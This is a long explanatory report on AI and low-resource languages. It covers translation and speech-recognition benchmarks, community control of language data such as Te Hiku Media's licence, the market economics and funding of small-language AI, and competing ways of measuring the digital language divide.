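This tested only the translation into English, because the model answered by choosing an option and nobody had to translate an explanation back into Inuktitut. The BLEU scores suggest that translating into Inuktitut is much harder. They probably exaggerate the difference, since Inuktitut packs a lot of meaning into long words and BLEU counts an almost correct word as wrong. On chrF++, which also compares letters, the scores are closer, at 51.2 into English and 45.7 into Inuktitut.

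Errors also compound. Suppose that translating the question, answering it with the LLM, and translating the answer back each succeed 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the user gets a correct answer about 73% of the time. A user who doesn't read English can't check which step failed.

Translation can still be useful without an LLM. Microsoft reports that teachers in Nunavut now use its translator to write report card comments in Inuktitut for families who speak no other language. A teacher who knows the child and the family is better placed to catch a mistake than someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness.

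### How many languages can AI translate?

Meta's No Language Left Behind project showed in 2022 that a single system could translate 200 languages well. UN DESA's *Mind your language* reports a February 2025 speech in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google Translate had added more than 110 languages in a year. That brought its total to 249, including 60 African languages, and Google was working towards 1,000.

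The broadest system is Meta's Omnilingual MT, from March 2026, which translates from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. Some of its models were built by continued training of Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 13.1 on chrF++ when translating from English into low-resource languages, and 30.8 after Alastruey and colleagues trained it further on text in many languages.

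Far fewer languages have translation that people could rely on. Alastruey and colleagues estimated that the system could translate just over 400 languages into English well enough to convey the core meaning of a sentence most of the time, compared with about 200 for earlier models. This is real progress, but about three-quarters of the languages on the list do not meet this fairly low standard. The estimate also relied on passages from the Bible, and quality may be lower for a medical question or a text message.

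Translation into small languages is harder to do and to check. Human judges who assessed the output of various systems found very few good translations from French into Zarma, a language of Niger, or from English into Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead, and automatic scoring did not penalize this properly.

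### Languages that people rarely write

Many small languages are mainly spoken rather than written, so their speakers may have little use for a text-only chatbot. Speech recognition turns speech into text, which an LLM can answer or translate. Speech recognition can also make recorded stories and speeches searchable.

The largest system is Omnilingual ASR, also from Meta, which covers more than 1,600 languages. According to Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, more than 500 of these had never been covered by any speech recognition system. The model first learned general patterns of speech from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio, then learned to transcribe speech from a much smaller set of transcribed recordings. Local organizations recruited and paid native speakers to provide some of the transcribed recordings. Those recordings cover more than 300 languages,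 with an average of ten hours each.

Keren and colleagues report a character error rate of 10% or less in 78% of the 1,570 languages they included. This rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra letters per 100 letters in the correct transcript. The result depended heavily on the amount of transcribed audio. About 95% of languages with at least ten hours of it had an error rate below 10%, compared with only 36% of those with less.

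Much of the test material also came from a collection of mostly religious recordings. In one experiment, a version of the model got about 3% of characters wrong on that collection and 20% wrong on the newly commissioned recordings. The new recordings covered different languages, often with less training data, so the subject matter explains only part of the difference, but a recognizer for everyday use has to work on more than religious speech.

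Other researchers have since tested Omnilingual ASR. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 speech models on 39 African languages, and Omnilingual ASR performed best by a clear margin. Its most accurate version had a median character error rate of 9% and a word error rate of 34%, which is higher because a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. The most compact version, which would suit a cheap device, got 54% of words wrong. The best model from any developer other than Meta got 96% wrong, although 19 of the 52 models had trained only on English and the comparison left out commercial systems such as Gemini.

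Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026), in *AfriVox*, did include Gemini. They also tested Sahara v2, a system from Intron, a speech technology company where several of them work. These are some of the word error rates, in percent:

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual ASR | Sahara v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Yoruba | 27 | 32 | 18 |
| Hausa | 31 | 42 | 20 |
| Igbo | 50 | 57 | 23 |
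| Shona | 71 | 20 | 29 |
| Twi | 78 | 53 | 11 |
| Ga | 75 | 102 | 11 |

An error rate can exceed 100% because a system may add words that nobody said. The test used a faster version of Omnilingual ASR, not the most accurate one.

Awobade and colleagues warn that official support for a language means little by itself. OpenAI's older Whisper model officially covers Yoruba, Hausa and Shona, but had error rates of 94%, 95% and 110% in those languages. Omnilingual ASR lists Pashto, a major language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, but *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) found that the model's smallest version got 45% to 48% of words wrong.

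Sahara had the lowest error rate in 12 of the 20 languages, including Ga, a Ghanaian language with about 700,000 speakers. Awobade and colleagues created part of the test data, so Sahara may have had some advantage. Even so, the results suggest that a company focused on a region can build a model that does much better than a global one in languages the global model handles badly. Training on regional languages can also improve a global model. When Awobade and colleagues trained a general speech model from Alibaba on about 280 hours each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, its error rate fell by up to 54%.

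Word error rates can make a system look worse or better than it is. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) argues that they understate how well models perform in tonal languages, where a model may learn most of the sounds but still get many whole words wrong. By contrast, Awobade and colleagues removed accent marks before scoring. In Yoruba these marks show tone, which can distinguish one word from another, so the scores leave out some errors that matter to readers.

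Natural conversation is harder to transcribe than the clear, prepared speech used in many tests. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tested leading systems on YouTube recordings in varieties of Arabic and several Asian languages, most of which have far more speakers than the languages discussed here. The systems struggled with background noise and multiple speakers even when they did well on standard tests. If the LLM doesn't know the speaker's language, the transcript must also be translated, which can add further errors.

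### Teaching a language in the prompt

A user can also include a grammar and a dictionary with a request, and the model can use them to answer without further training. This could help languages that have almost no web pages but that a linguist has described in a book. However, the model has to find the right entry and apply the right rule in every sentence, and a dictionary rarely lists every form of a word. The grammar and dictionary also take up tokens, which the user may have to pay for with every request.

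Models learn something from examples in a prompt. When Zamir and colleagues gave GPT-5 five translated sentences, its BLEU score rose from 12.0 to 14.8 for Inuktitut into English and from 3.6 to 5.6 in the other direction. A score of 5.6 is still too low for the translations to be much use. Speech recognition benefited more. Keren and colleagues left 32 languages out of a model's training, then gave it ten transcribed recordings in each. It got 14.4% of characters wrong, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. But half of the 32 were high-resource languages such as German, and the model may have been trained on close relatives of many of them.

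In a similar experiment, Keren and colleagues found that examples close in meaning to the target sentence reduced errors more than examples chosen for variety. Alastruey and colleagues' translation system uses the same principle. It searches a collection of translated sentences for ones similar to the new sentence and adds them to the prompt, which improves quality when the collection has relevant sentences. None of these experiments used a grammar. They show that a model can imitate relevant examples, which is easier than working from written rules.

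### Is there a way around missing data?

One of the strongest statements against this kind of optimism comes from Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025). In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, they wrote that the only solution for low-resource languages is to build good training datasets, and that "from a technical standpoint, there is no workaround." Four of the five researchers published BYOL two months later.

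The two papers are more compatible than they sound. Misra and colleagues were writing about how well an LLM can work directly in a language, and BYOL also treats direct training as hopeless when there is too little text. Translating through English gets around that problem by letting speakers use an LLM that doesn't work in their language. But translation systems and speech recognizers need data of their own, and even teaching an LLM a language through a prompt requires written examples.

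The amount of data needed has fallen. In 2013 Kornai assumed that machine translation needed about a billion words in each language. BYOL puts the threshold for trying direct training at about 5 million, although Zamir and colleagues call that boundary indicative. The case that AI narrows the divide is strong for the many languages whose available text now falls between those two figures.

The case that AI narrows the divide is weaker for languages with little available text. Inuktitut had an unusual advantage because Nunavut's legislature had produced its proceedings in both Inuktitut and English, and the territory's government helped Microsoft collect more text. For a language without such an archive, people would first have to create one.

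## The case that funding and community control decide the outcome

On a third view, funding and control affect the divide more than any improvement in the models. Creating an archive takes money, and somebody has to decide who may use it. Some who hold this view doubt that any technology can rescue a language whose speakers have no political power. Others think AI could help, but expect companies to take a community's language without giving it a say. Policy writers argue more narrowly that small languages bring in too little money to interest companies. If the doubters are right, new funding for AI will do little for endangered languages, whereas the policy writers think it could do a lot.

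### Four villages in Tibet

Gerald Roche, a politics scholar at La Trobe University in Melbourne, says in *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* that AI will make hardly any difference to communities under pressure to adopt a dominant language. He did research in four villages on the Tibetan Plateau where about 8,000 Tibetans speak Manegacha, a distinct language.

Roche describes economic, social and political obstacles. China has about 300 languages, but most of the money goes to Mandarin. Manegacha has no schools, books, street signs or emergency services, and a government that doesn't fund these is unlikely to fund AI in the language. Manegacha speakers also face discrimination, both as Tibetans in China and as a minority among Tibetans. They cannot organize to demand better because China tightly restricts civil society. Roche expects no help from AI companies because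 they exist to make a profit.

The economic obstacle looks the easiest to overcome, because funders other than the Chinese state could pay for the work. Meta's speech recognition project, for example, commissioned recordings in more than 300 languages. But somebody would still have to record people in the villages, which is difficult where people can't organize freely.

The other two obstacles would remain even if AI cost nothing. A fluent Manegacha chatbot would not give the villages a school or stop their neighbours looking down on them. Roche also mentions that Google Translate has added Tibetan. This may help any Manegacha speakers who read Tibetan, but it does nothing for Manegacha and could even make Tibetan a little more useful by comparison.

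Four villages under one government are limited evidence for a claim about thousands of communities. Roche expects other states to neglect minority languages too, and many do, but Norway and New Zealand pay for language technology. The argument also rests on evidence about what causes language loss, not on measurements of AI's effect on language shift. It is most convincing for languages whose speakers live under hostile or indifferent governments.

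### Data without a say

Chenai Chair leads the African Languages Hub of Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers who work on language technology. In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), Chair recalls that people who thought internet access was the real problem used to laugh advocates of African-language AI out of the room. Now companies that want new markets are rushing to collect language data, and Chair's advice is to "follow the money."

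Chair worries that the people who supply the data will benefit little from it, especially if others build the technology. Some countries have weak data protection laws, so people may not know what will happen to their recordings. Choosing some languages before others could worsen political tensions. The small groups that digitized their own languages may miss the meetings where others make the decisions because they can't get visas or afford the flights.

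The risk of surveillance is different because it grows as the technology improves. A speech recognizer that lets a clinic transcribe what patients say would also let the police transcribe phone calls. Speakers of a language that software can't transcribe have some protection from this. Chair presents surveillance as a possibility and doesn't give a case in which language data led to it, but that possibility would be a good reason for people like the Manegacha speakers to hesitate.

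Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, calls it a "dataset fallacy" to assume that a language's presence in training data means its speakers are included. Olofsson works on AI governance for the United Nations but writes here in a personal capacity. A model that can translate a sentence into Yoruba may still be unfit to give public health advice in that language. In a typical large project, outsiders decide how to gather and label the data and what counts as a working system, while speakers bear the consequences when it fails.

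Olofsson wants communities to be able to make decisions about their data, not just comment on them. But the title's claim that the gap isn't closing goes further than its evidence. That claim relies partly on SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark that found a large gap between English and most of the 517 African languages it covered. A single round of testing can't show whether that gap is closing.

Community control is also separate from quality. Meta's Omnilingual ASR does better than most of its rivals in African languages, though no African community controls it, and a community could own a speech recognizer that gets half the words wrong. The case for control is stronger on who benefits, who can object and who decides what the system is for. Local control may also improve quality, since local people are more likely to notice when a system misunderstands them, but neither Chair nor Olofsson tests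 this.

### Why the market leaves small languages out

Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, that market forces have not produced the investment low-resource languages need and are unlikely to. Birnie (2025) explains in *No language left behind?* that for-profit companies want many users, which small languages can't supply.

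The difficulty is that much of the cost is fixed. A developer has to collect speech, check translations and test the system whether a language has 50,000 speakers or 50 million. Suppose this costs $1 million per language, one speaker in ten uses the product, and each user brings in $2 a year after running costs:

| Speakers | Users | Income per year | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
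| 50 million | 5 million | $10 million | 0.1 |
| 5 million | 500,000 | $1 million | 1 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | $100,000 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | $10,000 | 100 |

A company that wants its money back within five years needs to earn $200,000 a year, which requires 100,000 users and therefore a language with a million speakers. Only about 400 languages have that many speakers.

Cross-lingual transfer reduces the fixed cost of supporting a language. If that cost falls to $100,000, it can be recovered within five years for a language with as few as 100,000 speakers. This is the main economic argument that AI narrows the divide.

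However, the company should count only the extra income from supporting a language, and most speakers of minority languages also speak a dominant one. Suppose nine in ten of the users would otherwise have used the product in French or Spanish. Supporting their own language then brings in only a tenth as much extra income, and the threshold goes back up to a million speakers, which cancels the whole saving from cheaper technology. If the company leaves the language out, it loses little income and most of the speakers can still use the product, but not in their own language.

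A company also has little reason to pay for data that it would share. If it publishes a good collection of Fijian speech, competitors can train on the recordings for free, so each company would rather wait for another to pay. Governments and charities don't have this problem, because they want as many developers as possible to use the data.

Developers clearly have motives other than profit, since the numbers above would not have justified Meta's building translation for well over a thousand languages. Developers' effort also follows speaker numbers only loosely, and European languages get an unusually large share of it for their size. A company might neglect a small language because of the numbers above, but public money or a research programme can support the work anyway.

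Schlaepfer suggests that governments award public contracts only to developers that invest in more languages. Since nobody can pay for thousands of languages at once, Schlaepfer also wants criteria for choosing investments that bring "the most benefit for the most people." Those criteria would probably favour languages like Swahili and Burmese. At $1 million per language, the cost per speaker is 2 cents for a language with 50 million speakers and $125 for Manegacha. A funder who wants to serve as many people as possible will therefore choose different languages from one who wants to keep languages alive.

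### What the law requires

Governments could also have a legal duty to pay. In Europe, the main possible sources of that duty are two treaties of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization. The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages (1992) commits states to promoting these languages. The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities (1995) protects the rights of the people who speak them. Article 11 of the Charter and Article 9 of the Convention deal with the media.

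Birnie finds that both treaties support digital uses of a language only by implication. Their drafters were thinking of radio and television, which a national government can regulate much more easily than a global platform. Not every member of the Council of Europe has ratified the treaties, and ratifying states have some flexibility in how they apply them. Birnie also cites a 2012 study by McMonagle, which concluded that states and the Charter's own monitoring committee had largely overlooked new technology.

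Olofsson concludes that no major jurisdiction has a rule to stop an agency from using a high-risk AI system that is reliable in one local language and unreliable in another. The EU's AI Act does not require a high-risk system to work equally well in the languages of the people it serves, according to Olofsson. South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI treaty don't address the matter. General discrimination law might sometimes help the people affected, but they would have to discover the failure first.

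### How community control works

An ordinary open licence lets anyone reuse a recording for any purpose. A company can train a model on it, then charge the community that made the recording for access to the model. Supporters of data sovereignty believe a community should decide how others use data about it, and they want licences that let it do so.

The best-known example comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio and technology charity in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, the country's public radio broadcaster. Te Hiku Media uses a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. A person or group that uploads a recording to Te Hiku's transcription service remains its guardian. If the customs that apply to the recording allow it, guardians can share it within their organization or let Te Hiku use it to improve the service.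 For example, the customs may permit sharing a news interview but not a family's genealogy.

Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who describes data as a living treasure that people look after but don't own. Craig also worries that if Māori keep handing data to companies that don't care about them, its economic value will leave the community.

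Te Hiku has produced working tools. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes a Māori-speaking artificial voice and Kaituhi, a transcription website that Te Hiku built with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science. Te Hiku has also released Rongo, a pronunciation app described in Scoop's *Te Hiku Media*. MBIE, the government ministry that funds much of this work, calls Te Hiku's transcription of Māori and New Zealand English accurate. PulseAugur's *Te Hiku Media builds ethical AI for Te Reo Māori transcription*, a summary written by AI, reports that Te Hiku's first speech model was 86% accurate, which the team thought too low. If that figure refers to words, the model got about one in seven wrong.

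Te Hiku is now building Papa Reo, a platform that smaller Indigenous communities could use to make their own speech tools. The government put NZ$13 million into it in 2019, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. That funding runs for seven years from 2020, so it averages a little under NZ$2 million a year and is nearly over.

A community can therefore own its data outright and still depend on government funding for the next version of its software. Te Māngai Pāho, the public body that funds Māori-language broadcasting, expected to lose NZ$16 million of temporary funding in 2026/27, about a quarter of its total. The New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026) announces NZ$48 million for Māori broadcasting over four years, an average of NZ$12 million a year. Neither sum is for AI, but broadcasters make the recordings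 that speech tools are trained on.

Masakhane's African Languages Hub faces a different problem, because it works across a continent with more than 2,000 languages. Chair told the AI Now Institute that a team collecting data in a village may need approval from a chief or headman, and has to explain to residents why the work is worthwhile. Local customs sometimes keep women from taking part, which would leave their voices out of the data unless the team finds a way to include them.

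Some communities refuse to have their language recorded. Young people may want to record it because it connects them with their families, while elders oppose recording because they consider the language personal or want to protect the community. Chair says collectors must record and accept a refusal, but admits to having no general answer about who owns a language. Official language councils could help, though a council might approve a project that many speakers dislike. Individual consent isn't enough either, because one willing speaker can supply enough recordings to start training a model that affects everyone else.

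### Does restricting data shut a language out?

Developers can't train a model on recordings they aren't allowed to use. If a language has only one substantial archive, closing it may keep the language out of general models altogether. Closing the archive also removes data that could have helped a model learn related languages.

The market makes this worse. A company that expects to earn $10,000 a year from a language will not pay lawyers to negotiate a licence. It will use whatever is free and leave out the rest. Speakers of a large language might be able to bargain with a company like Google, but speakers of a small one could find that no company is willing to negotiate.

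A language can have restricted archives and still be present in general models, as Māori is. Microsoft trained its BYOL model for Māori on web pages and translated English, so Te Hiku's restrictions on its own recordings did not prevent Microsoft from building it. The example also shows that licences give little control over text that is already online. Licences probably matter most for speech and unpublished archives. Languages with almost no web pages would have to rely on these same sources.

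Supporters of restrictions can reply that guardians can still allow uses they approve of, in return for some benefit. They can also share a tool without sharing the data behind it. Te Hiku, for example, lets other people's software send audio to its speech recognizer and get back a transcript, but keeps the recordings used to build the recognizer. Papa Reo's plans include Pacific languages, so work on one language could help related ones within a platform that an Indigenous organization runs.

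This works only if the community can afford to build something good. Intron, which outperformed global companies in several African languages, is a technology company with its own staff and funding. A community of 8,000 people that withholds its recordings and has no engineers will have neither a local tool nor a global one. Some communities may still prefer that, particularly if they fear surveillance, but they should understand this consequence before they decide.

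### Who is paying

The largest recent effort is a coalition that the Gates Foundation announced on September 21, 2026. The foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane and the World Bank. The signatories want 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI to be able to use it in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build shared data, measure progress, turn the data into tools and protect the people who use them.

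The announcement names no sum for this work. A week earlier, the foundation had pledged at least $1 billion over two years, but Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that this money is for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. The pledge is not specifically for languages, though some of it may pay for language data, because a tool for farmers in Malawi has to understand Chichewa.

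The coalition is also still deciding how to govern itself. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each member has promised and that the foundation may press members to fill gaps. Members have different ideas about data. The text they signed, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for openly licensed data that every developer can use, as well as consent, data sovereignty and local ownership. These aims can conflict, because a community that releases a recording under an open licence gives up most of its power to refuse later uses. Mozilla Data Collective, a member, runs a platform where communities can share datasets on their own terms, which might offer a compromise.

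A target that counts people also gives the coalition little reason to reach the smallest languages. If 5,000 languages average 10,000 speakers each, they have 50 million speakers in total. The coalition could leave out all 5,000 and still achieve more than 98% of its goal.

Projects in Africa and India already have some results. Masakhane's hub builds datasets and tries to keep older ones available after their funding ends, including those of the Lacuna Fund, an earlier programme for poorer countries. Chair doesn't name a budget and says more about how the hub collects data than about tools that people use. In India, Google has been funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in the country. This should capture dialects that a collection from the big cities would miss.

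India's government runs Bhashini, a programme of language tools that has joined the Gates coalition. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that the Indian company Sarvam AI has launched models for 22 of the country's languages, and that the government planned to buy another 20,000 advanced AI chips. India's constitution recognizes 22 languages, so official status seems to have shaped Sarvam's choice. Most of the 22 have millions of speakers, and India has hundreds of other languages.

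European governments have been funding language technology for longer, and people already use the results, such as Norway's keyboards and spellcheckers for the Sámi languages. These tools are simpler than a chatbot, but they help people write the languages themselves. They also depend on steady public support, which a grant for a single project can't guarantee.

The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, offers guidance instead of money. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026) introduces the "minimum viable dataset" (MVD), the data a language needs for a particular use of AI. A community that wants its language to be searchable online needs less data than one that wants a translator or a chatbot. In *Finalizing the MVD Framework* (2026), Vergnolle shared an AI tool's summary of the draft with the working group. The summary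 describes two main parts. The first is an index of how ready a language is for AI, and the second sets out the data the language would need for each capability.

The framework also covers consent and ownership, and it lets the community choose the goal, which partly answers Chair and Olofsson's objection to outsiders setting the goals. But communities can't yet use it easily, because CODI has yet to turn the report into a practical toolkit. CODI also has no money of its own to offer for the work. After joining the Gates coalition, CODI (2026) called on funders to treat languages as core infrastructure and on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

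### What AI companies promised in New Delhi

Several developers had already made a promise about testing in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at the India AI Impact Summit on February 19, 2026. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, and Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen.

The two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments are voluntary. One is about publishing data on how people use AI. Under the other, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), companies will work with governments and local organizations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in underrepresented languages and cultures. They remain free to choose their own tools and methods.

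This promise to improve testing doesn't oblige a company to support any particular language, reach any level of quality or fix the problems it finds. Better tests could still matter a good deal. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment a massive step forward, but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to run evaluations, and companies to publish their own results and tell communities what has improved. They also want tests suited to local conditions. For instance, a health test translated from English may include few questions about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries.

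Some signatories are doing relevant work, but it is hard to credit the commitments for it. Anthropic has gathered better training data in ten Indian languages, including Tamil, Gujarati and Urdu, and reports that this improved its models. It also intends to publish tests of tasks in fields such as farming and law, which it is working on with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organization that supplies language data. But Anthropic had announced this work by February 17, two days before the summit commitments, according to *Anthropic Opens Bengaluru Office to Strengthen Indian Language Capabilities, Partnerships* (Goulart, 2026). The ten languages are also among the most widely spoken in India.

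Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that most multilingual safety benchmarks still covered only 10 to 20 languages. The Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers, so it has little reason to exaggerate the gap in coverage.

Companies face no penalty if they do nothing. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the summit created no means of enforcement. Signatories are expected to report progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which developers describe their own practices. They agreed to publish their findings on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group mentions no such deadline for the work on languages.

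## How the divide is measured

Researchers who conclude that the divide is widening have often measured something different from those who conclude that it is narrowing. Some count web pages or models, some test the answers that models give, and some count users. Even researchers with identical counts can disagree, because some compare two languages by the difference between their counts and others by the ratio.

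### Absolute and relative gaps

In an invented example, a major language goes from 10,000 models to 15,000 in a year, while a small one goes from 5 to 15:

| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Major language | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Small language | 5 | 15 |
| Absolute gap | 9,995 | 14,985 |
| Ratio | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The divide is wider when measured by the absolute gap, which has grown by half, but narrower when measured by the ratio, which has halved.

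The two measures can give opposite results for years. If the major language kept growing by half every year and the small one kept tripling, the absolute gap would grow for nine years, even though the small language would overtake the major one in the eleventh year.

Ratios can also change sharply when the numbers are small. A language that goes from one model to two has doubled its total, perhaps because one student uploaded a class project. Researchers can't calculate a ratio for a language with no models, so those who rely on ratios leave out the worst-off languages. Neither kind of gap shows whether any of the small language's 15 models is good enough to use, which is probably what its speakers most want to know.

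### Text

Text is fairly easy to count. Researchers measure, for example, a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of words in FineWeb2. Khanna and Li also calculate a representation score, which is positive when a language has a larger digital presence than expected for its number of speakers.

A language's share of web pages can mislead researchers who track it over time. If the number of pages in a language doubles but the rest of the web grows faster, the language's share falls, even though developers have twice as much text in it to train on.

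The best-known classification of languages by their data comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), published before ChatGPT's release. It sorted 2,485 languages into six classes using the number of Wikipedia pages in each language, as a measure of how much ordinary text exists, and the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues of language data. Labelled datasets are those that people have annotated for a particular task.

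| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Maltese | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Korean, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

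Class 0 contains 88% of the languages but about 15% of the speakers. Joshi and colleagues thought it would probably be impossible to improve these languages' position in the digital world. They expected new training methods that learn from ordinary text to leave Class 0 languages further behind, because these languages had almost no such text.

The classes remain a standard reference, but they are out of date. Zamir and colleagues built their own four tiers from word counts because the amount of web text in many languages has changed substantially since 2020. The classes also depend on where researchers look for data. *Surveying the Technology Support of Languages* (Grützner-Zahn, Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight attempts to measure the divide and cites a study in which adding one more source of data moved 87 languages to a different class. Joshi and colleagues also counted datasets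 without regard to size, so a labelled collection of 500 sentences counts as much as one of 5 million.

No count of text shows whether anyone has built something useful with it.

### Models and tools

Counts of models on Hugging Face reflect more closely what speakers can use, but they leave out closed products such as Gemini. The Digital Language Support scale also covers commercial tools. In *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale*, Simons, Thomas and White (2022) developed the scale from the lists of supported languages on the websites of 143 digital tools. Ethnologue, a widely used catalogue of the world's languages, reports each language's level on the scale.

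They divided the tools into seven categories. From most to least widely available, these are online content, keyboards and fonts, spelling tools, translated menus, machine translation, speech processing and virtual assistants. A language gets 0 to 4 points in each category, depending on how many tools support it, for a maximum of 28. Simons and colleagues then sorted 7,829 languages into five levels, which *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* describes in roughly these terms:

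| Level | Typical support | Languages in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Thriving | Everything below, plus virtual assistants | 33 |
| Vital | Several tools of the kinds below, plus some speech processing | 95 |
| Ascending | Some spell checking, translated menus or machine translation | 401 |
| Emerging | Some content, keyboards or fonts | 3,304 |
| Still | None | 3,996 |

The scale is designed to exclude the number of speakers. Latin ranked 80th in the world, while Aimaq, which has nearly two million speakers, had no support.

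Simons and colleagues found that languages tend to acquire tools in a predictable order, so a language with machine translation usually has a spellchecker already. They give less credit for a tool that arrives out of order, because a large company may have released it as a one-off charitable gesture, with nobody to maintain it. This was a sensible precaution in 2022, but multilingual models now produce many tools out of order. Meta's Omnilingual ASR recognizes speech in more than 500 languages that no earlier system covered, and many of them probably have no spellchecker. The scale could therefore understate what generative AI has added.

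The measure used by Simons and colleagues also misses tools made for a single small language, because they looked mainly at the most popular products. Te Hiku's Māori transcription website would probably not count, although it is the sort of tool that supporters of community control most want.

### Europe's equality metric

The European Union funded a more detailed measure for 89 European languages. *Digital Language Equality* (Gaspari, Grützner-Zahn and colleagues, 2023) defines equality as a state in which every language has the technology and the surrounding conditions it needs to prosper in the digital age. The metric has one score for technology and another for surrounding conditions.

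A language's technological score is the sum of the points given to each of its datasets and tools in a European catalogue. In a worked example, a collection of financial text gets 5 points for being a text collection, 0.75 for having three kinds of annotation, 3.5 for a licence that allows research use, and smaller amounts for other features, for a total of 14.05.

Neither the size nor the quality of a resource affects its points. Gaspari and colleagues considered setting a minimum size but decided against it, partly because small datasets are common in small languages and developers can combine them. The score is also a running total that tends to rise for every language as the catalogue grows, so only comparisons between languages show whether the gap is changing.

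In February 2023, German and Spanish had about half the technological score of English, while Polish, Dutch and Swedish had about a sixth. Two years later, *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (Rehm, Grützner-Zahn and Barth, 2025) found English still far ahead, followed by German, Spanish and French. It also describes multilingual models that do surprisingly well in languages such as Slovenian and Latvian after training on little text in them. A language can therefore stay far behind on the technological score while AI gets much better at using it.

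The contextual score runs from 0 to 1 and combines 12 factors from areas such as the economy, education and research. When the team asked language experts to check early versions, some objected that Irish and the Celtic languages of Britain scored too high. The wealth of Ireland and the United Kingdom had raised these scores, even though English dominates in both countries and receives most of the AI funding. The team then lowered the scores of declining languages and of those that compete with English as an official language.

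The same language can score quite differently on different measures. Grützner-Zahn and colleagues point out that Digital Language Support places Hungarian a level above Latvian, though the two have similar scores on the European metric. Digital Language Support also places Latvian, Occitan and Yiddish on the same level, though their European scores are far apart.

The size of the worst-off group also varies, from about half of languages in Simons and colleagues' scheme to 88% in Joshi and colleagues'. The two teams covered different sets of languages and used different criteria for the bottom group. A Bible website is enough to lift a language out of the bottom level of Simons and colleagues' Digital Language Support scale, but it doesn't change the language's class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme.

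### Readiness for AI

Occhini and colleagues built the EQUATE index to measure how feasible it would be to develop AI for a language, rather than how much AI the language has now. They gathered 29 features for each of 6,003 languages and grouped the features into three dimensions: AI resources (such as web text, keyboards and existing models), socioeconomic conditions (such as income, schooling and the language's official status), and digital infrastructure (such as phones, computers and internet speeds).

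They calculate the index in four steps:

1. They put each numerical feature on a scale from 0.01 to 1, after taking the logarithm of those that vary enormously between languages.
2. They combine the features within each dimension, giving more weight to those that experts ranked as more important. In one survey, 28 specialists in multilingual AI ranked the AI resources and put the amount of text in Common Crawl first. In another, 20 specialists in how people adopt technology ranked the other features.
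3. They multiply the three dimension scores together and take the cube root. This is a geometric mean, and it gives the dimensions equal weight.
4. They reduce the result for each yes-or-no feature that is missing, such as a national cybersecurity law.

A geometric mean penalizes imbalance, so fast internet and good schools cannot fully make up for having almost no data. A language that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three dimensions would get 0.43, compared with 0.63 from an ordinary average.

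Occhini and colleagues conclude that more than a thousand languages that AI does not yet serve well have the foundations for it. These include the 597 languages they highlight as ready but neglected.

The index also identifies languages with little digital text whose speakers live in places with good infrastructure, such as Hakka and Darija (Moroccan Arabic). Occhini and colleagues suggest that developers often favour Mandarin and Modern Standard Arabic instead.

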